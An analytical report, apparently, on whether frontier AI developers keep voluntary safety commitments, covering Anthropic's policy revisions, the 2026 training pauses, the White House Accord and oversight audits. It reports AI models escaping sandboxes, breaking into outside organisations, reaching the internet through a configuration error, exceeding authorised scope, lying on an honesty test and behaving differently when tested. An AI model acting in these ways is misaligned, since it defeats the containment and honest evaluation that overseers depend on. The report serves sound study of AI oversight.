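Some people who worry about AI want governments to stop the most dangerous work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

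Someone could agree with all of this and still advise a developer in the meantime. Those who want to end cooperation must also argue that cooperating makes binding limits less likely or developers more dangerous. They can offer three reasons.

A published safety policy, outside testers and respected researchers on staff give a developer legitimacy by making it look supervised, even if none of them can stop a release. Hoffman raised the same concern, on a smaller scale, about OpenAI's board seat.

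A researcher who joins a developer isn't available to a regulator or an advocacy group, and may be less free to criticise the company. The company can also change its mind about the work. In mid-2024, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that this triggered no outside accountability mechanism. But some safety research needs access to the most advanced models, so a researcher who leaves may have to give up that research.

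**Delay.** Legislators who can point to a voluntary commitment have an excuse to wait. Britain may be an example, since it set up its testing institute in 2023 but had not passed its proposed frontier AI bill by early 2026. But governments can have other reasons not to legislate, including wanting to help their own companies. Developers' voluntary policies also provided material for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Of the three reasons, this one has the most evidence against it.

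The argument is stronger for advocates than for governments. An advocacy group has limited staff and can lend its reputation only so many times. A government can test a developer's models while its legislature writes a law, so it has to choose between the two only if it lets the tests replace the law.

### How one study rates voluntary commitments

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, by Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute, gives critics a more systematic case. Rost asked the same six questions about each of six arrangements. They included American courts' use of sentencing software and, as a comparison, international nuclear inspections. His criteria were:

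- *legitimacy*: whether the people bound by a decision get public reasons they could accept
- *accountability*: whether an outside body can see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences
- *corrigibility*: whether outsiders can correct or stop the AI system
- *non-domination*: whether the people affected can challenge decisions
- *subsidiarity*: whether decisions are made at the lowest level that can handle them
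- *resilience*: whether the arrangement survives if one part fails

He gave each answer one of four grades: strong, adequate, strained or failing. These are his results for four of the arrangements:

| Criterion | US regulation of AI medical devices | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
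| Corrigibility | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Voluntary commitments did worst because the developers write the standards, test themselves against them and decide what the results mean. Rost gives the example of Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safety policy, which some outside observers saw as a weakening. No outside body could object or demand a justification. The medical device regulator did much better, mainly because it can recall a product.

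These grades are one person's judgement. Rost discloses that he also devised the framework and runs an organisation that studies this kind of problem. He says another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline grades. He also can't tell whether voluntary commitments score badly because the most capable AI is hard to govern or because they are voluntary.

Some of the results also depend on how Rost divided up the cases. The British institute fails on corrigibility because it can't make a developer change or withhold a model. Voluntary commitments get a better grade because developers can correct their own models, yet these are often the same developers the institute deals with. Rost also says the commitments have no external verification, although he reports elsewhere that some developers let the institute test models before release. Accountability might have looked better if he had judged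 the commitments and the institute together.

Rost graded how arrangements are designed, not how they perform, which is the biggest limit on using his grades as evidence of hollowing out. A badly designed commitment can still change what a conscientious developer does. His grades are good evidence that little would stop such a commitment from becoming hollow, but not that it already has.

A commitment can be weakened without becoming hollow. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it said so, and outsiders could respond. A developer that kept the promise in its policy but ignored it would have been closer to the Iraqi army, which padded its rolls with soldiers who weren't serving.

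### What leaving would cost

The main argument for staying is that a patron that leaves loses its access. Without advisers like those Chinchilla interviewed, it may have a more capable client and know less about what that client is doing.

If the British institute stopped cooperating with AI developers that give it access voluntarily, it would lose the chance to test their closed models before release, and no law would restore it. Unlike the Afghan army, which collapsed when its patron left, a developer would probably keep building and selling models, with fewer outsiders able to see a problem coming.

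This argument depends on the patron using what it learns. American advisers had excellent access in Iraq and reported the ghost soldiers for years. If an institute finds serious problems in a model and tells the developer privately, but the developer releases the model unchanged, the institute has gained information without reducing the risk. It could at least tell legislators, if its agreement with the developer allowed that.

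A worse patron may also take the first one's place. Biddle notes that Iraq could answer American threats by turning to Iran. By December 2014, Knights counted about 120,000 fighters in Shia militias, some of them backed by Iran, compared with 104,000 Iraqi front-line troops. The army's collapse explains much of the imbalance, but the militias were already taking a more open role in 2013.

If a safety-minded researcher resigns from an AI developer, the company may hire someone who objects less. If a funder withdraws, another investor may ask only for growth. A less careful developer might also overtake one that advocates had weakened. These risks are real, but anyone could use them to justify staying in any job or partnership, however little it achieved. They matter most when the person leaving had changed decisions that a replacement wouldn't have.

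El Salvador is the best historical argument for patience. If the United States had left in 1982 because reform had stalled, it would have had no part in the later reforms or the peace talks. But Ladwig attributes the client's compliance to strict conditions, so the case supports staying with such conditions much more than staying without them.

Bush's ultimatum suggests that threatening to leave can be more useful than leaving, since it worked while the United States still had aid to withdraw. An advocate or funder that ends a partnership for good can't make that threat again, so suspending cooperation until the developer meets a specific demand may be a better first step. If the developer doesn't care whether the partner returns, the partner learns that it would lose little influence by leaving permanently.

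### Telling a hollow partnership from a slow one

Slow reform can still be genuine. An observer might reasonably have called Quirino's reform hollow when he had reorganised only part of the Constabulary. SIGAR says that even in South Korea, Metz's example of success, it took decades to build a security force that could sustain itself.

A patron can look for these signs:

| What to check | Probably slow | Probably hollow |
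|---|---|---|
| Releases | The commitment has delayed or changed at least one | Every release has gone ahead as the developer first planned |
| Measurements | Some results are bad, and the reports include them | Reports count meetings, tests and policies, or bad grades disappear |
| Missed deadlines | The developer sets a new date and meets it | The developer or patron lowers the standard so that nobody has missed it |
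| Refusals | Outsiders find out when the developer denies access | Only the two partners know |
| Small failures | The developer fixes the cause | The same failure happens again on a larger scale |

Some of these signs are hard to see. Rost notes that if a developer refuses to give the British institute access to a model before release, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. An institute could fix this by publishing a list of the models it asked to test and the answers it received.

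A long run of releases without a delay is better evidence that a partnership is hollow than a short run. Suppose, as an invented example, that a working partnership would delay one release in five and a hollow one would never delay any. A working partnership would still go five releases in a row without a delay about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), so a run of five is weak evidence that the partnership is hollow. It would go fifteen in a row without a delay only about 3.5 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁵), so a run of fifteen would be good evidence. This assumes that each release is an independent test, which may not be true if the same executives make every decision.

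A developer might also plan its safeguards early enough that it never has to delay anything. The patron should then ask what the developer would have done without the commitment. Useful evidence might include a launch plan that changed after a test, or money moved to security because the developer's policy required it. A developer that has made such changes should be able to show an external evaluator some record of them, even if it can't publish that record.

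## Whether developers keep commitments that cost them

Publishing a safety policy requires little of a developer and may improve its reputation. A developer that delays a model, however, can lose customers to rivals that keep releasing theirs. The four views differ on what a developer does when keeping a promise would hurt its business. Persuasion works only if the developer believes in the safeguard enough to accept a loss. Ladwig's findings suggest that it will comply mainly when refusing would hurt it more. Elias's findings suggest that it will tend to refuse if the patron can't act alone. Critics of these partnerships expect it to keep the policy published but release the model anyway.

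Ladwig counts only disputes in which the client had refused, and that rule is useful here too. A company that keeps a promise to do safety research it was already planning reveals very little about what it would do if a safeguard threatened a launch.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described. News reports, leaks and outside analysis didn't count.

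OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The average was 52 per cent according to the abstract in the conference proceedings, but 53 in the text of Wang and colleagues' paper. The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each scored at least 60 per cent and were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

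Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them. The five companies that scored above zero (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50 per cent.

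The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing its defences. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also develop hardly any models, so they had few weights to protect.

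The scores can also be too generous, since a company may publish a description of a programme that barely functions. And they can't show whether the commitments changed a company's behaviour, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report this after six months. The original commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company could sign and never build a model they applied to.

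Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, is closer to a study of what companies did. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often in a weak form. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

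Testing before release was the commitment most likely to delay a product. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If that account is right, OpenAI ran the tests it had promised but left itself little room to act on a bad result.

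### Seoul and the companies' own rules

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies that set risk thresholds and the safeguards each threshold would require. A few more companies joined later. Williams and Freund count 12 companies, including Anthropic, that had such a policy by early 2026. If their count is complete, at least four of the original 16 had not kept even this promise, which was fairly easy to keep.

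Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that in February 2025 xAI published a draft safety policy that was mostly placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after the company's deadline. Gallagher also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that 12 companies published or updated policies in 2025 but that how well they worked was still uncertain.

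The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for cases where a developer has broken or changed its own policy. Gallagher describes three cases from the group's recent work in which a developer released a product that its policy arguably should have delayed.

xAI's policy of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that carries out tasks by itself. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

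In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy appeared to require safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) at that level. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. It said the policy's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

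That month Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, and its score on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2 rose to 84.6 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to running new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the mode ran on the older model, so the old evaluations applied, and then that Google had done additional tests which confirmed it was safe. A week later the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Even if she is right, Google may have tested the model properly and published the results late.

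None of the three companies admitted breaking its policy. Each interpreted the rule as either not applying or already met, much as Quirino offered the Americans a reorganised Constabulary that still answered to the Interior Ministry. The Americans could refuse that offer and withhold the weapons, but nobody had the authority to reject xAI's interpretation before the release. The xAI case also suggests that Ladwig's advice to write unambiguous conditions has a limit, because a company can still argue about which models a precise number covers.

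These examples can't show how often developers break their rules. The Midas Project looks for failures, and a developer that quietly postponed a launch to finish its tests would probably not appear in its records.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case for studying a costly promise, because the company made it early and published each revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The table is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the account by Williams and Freund.

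| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pledged to pause if safeguards were not ready in time |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the pledge, broadened an exception for competitors, and allowed six months instead of three between some assessments |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its current security standard had to stop |
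| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the general pledge to pause, and added risk reports and a list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research, and said Anthropic might pause in cases the policy didn't cover |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
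| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again, and reduced how many staff must see the complete risk reports |

Anthropic also gave reasons for the earlier changes. It said that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, and that the insiders it excluded in 2025 were few and added little to the risks. Some of these arguments are plausible, but the changes show how much of its policy a developer can alter before anyone would say it had abandoned it.

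The pledge was always conditional. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic promised to make the case for regulation to the US government. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pledge to be firm.

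### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, in which each company would lose by acting alone even if all would gain by acting together. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves into its recommendations for the industry.

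Another reason Karnofsky gave was that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model was just above a threshold, rather than just below it, could stop Anthropic's main business. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Still, his account is a warning to anyone who designs conditions, because the people who measured the danger worked for the company that stood to lose business if they found it.

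Gallagher quotes two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who had expected something like this. They wrote in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns, so even a developer that cared about safety would have to act as if it didn't.

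Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later viewed it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic could have kept its pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last option. They also point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and began publishing risk reports that cover some models it uses only internally. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a risk report that admits the danger and justifies proceeding would attract far less attention than a broken pledge.

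They also report that some people had lost trust in Anthropic and accused it of making the commitment look more binding than it was. Part of that charge is fair, because Anthropic failed to correct a common misunderstanding that helped its reputation. The harsher charge, that Anthropic broke its promise, depends on what the promise was. If Anthropic is right that it had never had to choose between pausing and falling behind, it withdrew the promise before having to keep it. A patron should take little comfort from that distinction, because a safeguard gives no protection in the situation it was meant for if the developer can cancel it as soon as it looks like a disadvantage.

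Anthropic had also kept its promise separate from its legal duties. Otherwise, California might have been able to enforce the promise under SB-53 until Anthropic changed it. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. The framework defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. California can therefore hold Anthropic to this less detailed document, while the more detailed one remains voluntary.

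### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. They also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | It will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
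| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | It will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | It makes no promise to delay, though it would strongly consider pausing |

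The last row is not in Anthropic's table, but it follows from what the other three rows leave out. It describes the situation that worries safety advocates most and is probably the most likely. Anthropic's first two promises apply only if there is clear or strong evidence about its competitors' private work, so they usually won't bind Anthropic when it is unsure about that work.

Anthropic can also change when the promises begin to apply. Under the July 2026 revision, the company would not consider the research threshold crossed merely because AI tools had made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools doubled it again, the overall pace would be unchanged and this part of the definition would not be met. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture runaway self-improvement, which this example does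 not involve. The argument is reasonable, but it came from the company that would have to delay if it crossed the threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allowed the company to reduce its own requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the competitor.

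OpenAI's approach is closer to Anthropic's second version than to its third. OpenAI starts from its full safeguards and may lower them if a rival is careless, while Anthropic now starts from a lower level and will raise it if its rivals are careful or far behind. OpenAI's approach is better for a patron, because the stronger safeguards stay in place when competitors' conduct is uncertain. But its promise to stay more protective than the careless rival adds little if that rival's safeguards are very weak. OpenAI could then weaken its own considerably and still keep the promise, so most of the restraint has to come from its judgement about overall risk.

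Client governments in the war cases had no such rivals to blame. AI developers do, and their excuse is partly true. This weakens the case for relying on persuasion, because a developer's leaders may be entirely sincere and still conclude that they should not keep an expensive promise alone.

Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation, and it has since done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would limit how fast developers could advance. He still considers a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, 30 November 2026. It would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds,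 according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This resembles the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind all developers.

### The pauses of 2026

The record up to this point supports the critics. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed expensive work.

| What the developer did | What came before | How it ended |
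|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training in August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | After two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training in August | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | A research model had gained limited access to the internet | Training resumed on 1 October |
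| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI dropped the planned October release |
| Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one in November | No specific incident, according to Anthropic | Training was due to begin in January 2027 |

Heath (2026) reported the first of these in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, gave the dates when work restarted. Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

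OpenAI's September pause is the best documented case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed.

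The training pause was a real interruption with a practical result. OpenAI later said that it had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other developers followed comparable standards. It did not publish a figure for the cost, which may have been smaller than the phrase suggests. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that demand for GPT-6 Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position may be able to serve paying customers with some of the machines that a training pause frees. Nothing published shows that OpenAI did this, but doing so would reduce the cost of a short pause.

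OpenAI's decision to cancel the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain in that way, because the company had already paid to develop the model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision in late September. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, called it one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour, but noted that the release was off "at least for now". The cancellation is the best evidence in the table that safety tests can stop a launch, though it would be weaker evidence if OpenAI released a slightly altered version under another name a few weeks later.

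Anthropic's November decision differs from the others because the company says no incident prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company would wait six weeks before the early training of its next model. It would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and install computers that better protect model weights. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called such delays costly. However, the company had kept releasing models in the preceding months, and the pause applied to general release.

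Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, even though a newly listed company has strong reasons to please its shareholders. A sceptic could say that the company waited until it had investors' money before telling them about the delay.

### What caused the pauses

Incidents are the simplest explanation for three of the five decisions, which came within days or weeks of a developer's models breaking into systems without permission. A company has its own reasons to stop such break-ins, since its models might damage its own systems next and the organisations they broke into might sue. Elias would class this as a case where interests match, so the pauses are weak evidence of how a developer would treat safeguards it doesn't want.

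A prior commitment may have contributed to OpenAI's decision in August to pause some work on its model Astra. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy, and that it had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. The policy requires safeguards during development at that level, so it seems to have affected the decision as intended. But the pause came less than a month after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI might have paused the work even without a written rule.

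Anthropic's policy, by contrast, does not appear to have required the company's November delay. Version 3.1 had only confirmed that Anthropic could pause in circumstances its promises didn't cover. The delay supports the view that a developer's leaders sometimes do more than they have promised, but it is less helpful to a patron, who can't plan around restraint that the developer never promised and may not repeat.

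Law probably had a limited direct effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic described these as their own decisions and no account mentions an order to stop. The possibility of lawsuits or new legislation may still have influenced them.

Publicity is harder to separate from the incidents because each incident produced so much of it. Siddiqui describes Altman telling OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival developers, after employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely. Amodei thinks this kind of pressure is stronger than people realise. When new employees choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, the staff a safeguard attracts can partly make up for the burden it puts on the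 developer.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doubts that it is enough. The author is Mowshowitz, one of the critics of OpenAI's reading of its policy. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when circumstances have forced its hand. He also objects that by competing to build the most capable AI, Anthropic encourages others to do the same. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

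No patron appears to have demanded any of these pauses in return for support, so they aren't clear cases of inducement or conditionality. They are closer to what South Vietnam did after the Tet Offensive, when the shock of the attack made its government more willing to do what its patron had long wanted. Unlike that government, though, the developers were partly responding to danger from their own products.

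All of these pauses were also fairly short. OpenAI stopped for days or weeks to repair faults it could find, and Anthropic set the length of its training delay in advance. A pause under the 2023 pledge would have had no fixed end. If a model had required protection that nobody yet knew how to build, Anthropic might have had to wait for years while its competitors continued. A developer might refuse a delay that long even if it would accept one of six weeks.

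### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be an example of a developer crossing a threshold it had defined beforehand and, without an accident or scandal, delaying a finished product because a safeguard wasn't ready. The evidence would be stronger if a competitor was about to release a similar model. One or two such examples would support the case for persuasion more than any number of published policies.

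Internal records could clarify past cases. OpenAI's written rule probably influenced the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra if the model had a launch date and then failed the rule, but probably didn't if executives had already decided to cancel and then looked for a justification. Meeting minutes and dated launch plans would show the order of events, though a developer would have little reason to release unflattering ones.

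The incidents of July and August alarmed the whole industry, so researchers could also check whether companies with detailed safety policies slowed down more than those without. The sample would be small, and companies with stronger policies may already have had more cautious leaders. But if there were no difference, it would be hard to argue that the policies had much effect.

Anthropic's safety goals offer a milder test. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by 6 October the company had met a goal due on 1 January 2027, which was to build a system that found weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as its paid outside testers. The goal was specific and the company had expressed only moderate confidence of reaching it, so meeting it is some evidence that Anthropic keeps its commitments. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and meeting the goal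 didn't require it to hold back a product.

A harder test comes in January 2027, when Anthropic is due to begin the training it delayed. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by the middle of that month, but the training will be more revealing. If the new computers aren't secure by then, Anthropic will have to choose between its schedule and the reason it gave for changing it. Waiting longer would be good evidence that the safeguards determine the schedule. Starting on time with the work complete would be less informative, since Anthropic would have given up only the six weeks it had already announced.

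## Whether outsiders can tell if commitments are carried out

A patron has to know whether its client has met the conditions for support and when to act on a threat to leave. Scholars of the war cases disagree about how often the real obstacle was that patrons lacked this knowledge.

### What the advisers knew

American officials rarely make military aid conditional. As Metz summarises the debate, Biddle, Macdonald and Baker blame conflicting interests, threats that clients don't believe, and poor monitoring. If a patron can't tell whether a battalion trained last month, it can't sensibly cut the battalion's fuel for failing to train.

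Metz rejects the last two explanations. She writes that monitoring capacity "has rarely (if ever) been a limiting factor", since even small teams of advisers reported the misuse. She also thinks threats could have been believable, since an adviser can make small changes to aid and has years to show that he follows through. In her view, the US Army preferred persuasion because persuasion protected the army's routines and kept civilian officials from interfering. She bases this on more than 100 interviews with American advisers and retired Iraqi generals, and on oral histories and declassified documents.

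She is probably right about Iraq, where the advisers knew about the ghost soldiers for years. But advisers can describe only the misuse they noticed, so interviews with them will tend to understate how much they missed. The advisers may also not have known how many ghost soldiers there were, since Iraq's partial count came only in 2014. They knew enough to demand honest rolls, but perhaps not enough to work out how much pay to withhold from which brigade.

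Biddle's description has mostly fitted AI developers. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. The danger may also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use, and testing the model won't reveal those. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Apollo wants to do the deeper evaluations it recommends, but its argument doesn't depend on who does them.

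Outsiders can easily check some commitments, such as a promise to publish a safety policy. But the evidence of whether staff follow that policy is mainly in logs, internal messages and employees' memories, and the developer controls access to all of these. Costly safeguards, such as protection against theft, are mostly hard to check for the same reason.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up:

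1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure staff fix any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

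The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards. These meetings may be legally risky, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. The law firm also notes that Illinois already requires safety audits.

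Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, and it would have kept the same promise as a company that paid for a thorough investigation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from rules that favoured accredited auditors, but her description of the gap is accurate.

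The design has two further weaknesses. First, the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. If a monitoring system is meant to review one in every thousand internal sessions, an auditor could confirm that it does so even if that is far too few. Second, the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board and is not sent to the government or the public under any of the four layers, so even a thorough audit could leave the patron knowing no more than before.

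Two months later the accord had produced mainly a timetable. The White House met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that it announced:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up the controls |
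| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Deadlines are an improvement, and Ladwig recommends setting one for every condition. But hiring an auditor is an input, like the rifles and training courses the US Army counted in Iraq. A company can meet the December deadline with an auditor who is allowed to see very little.

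### Outside review in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic had already written a form of outside review into Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). An external reviewer receives a nearly complete risk report, with omissions only where the law requires them or where they protect the company's legal rights. The reviewer has 30 days to comment publicly on the reasoning, the evidence and whether the omissions from the public version were justified. The reviewer can publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review, except confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

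The policy's rules on conflicts of interest are more specific than the accord's. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. A reviewer's income also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy doesn't specify who pays for the review.

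The review is required in only two cases. One is when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable. The other is when the trust asks for a review, which may be private.

Timing further limits the external review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the trust. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it, so the reviewer's public comments may well come after the decision they concern. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

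The reviewer also judges a document that Anthropic's staff wrote. A careful reader can find weak arguments in it but may not notice an incident that the staff left out. The policy offers some protection against such omissions, because at least 200 employees see the complete report and can flag breaches anonymously. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not assess the quality of the results.

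### Evaluators inside the companies

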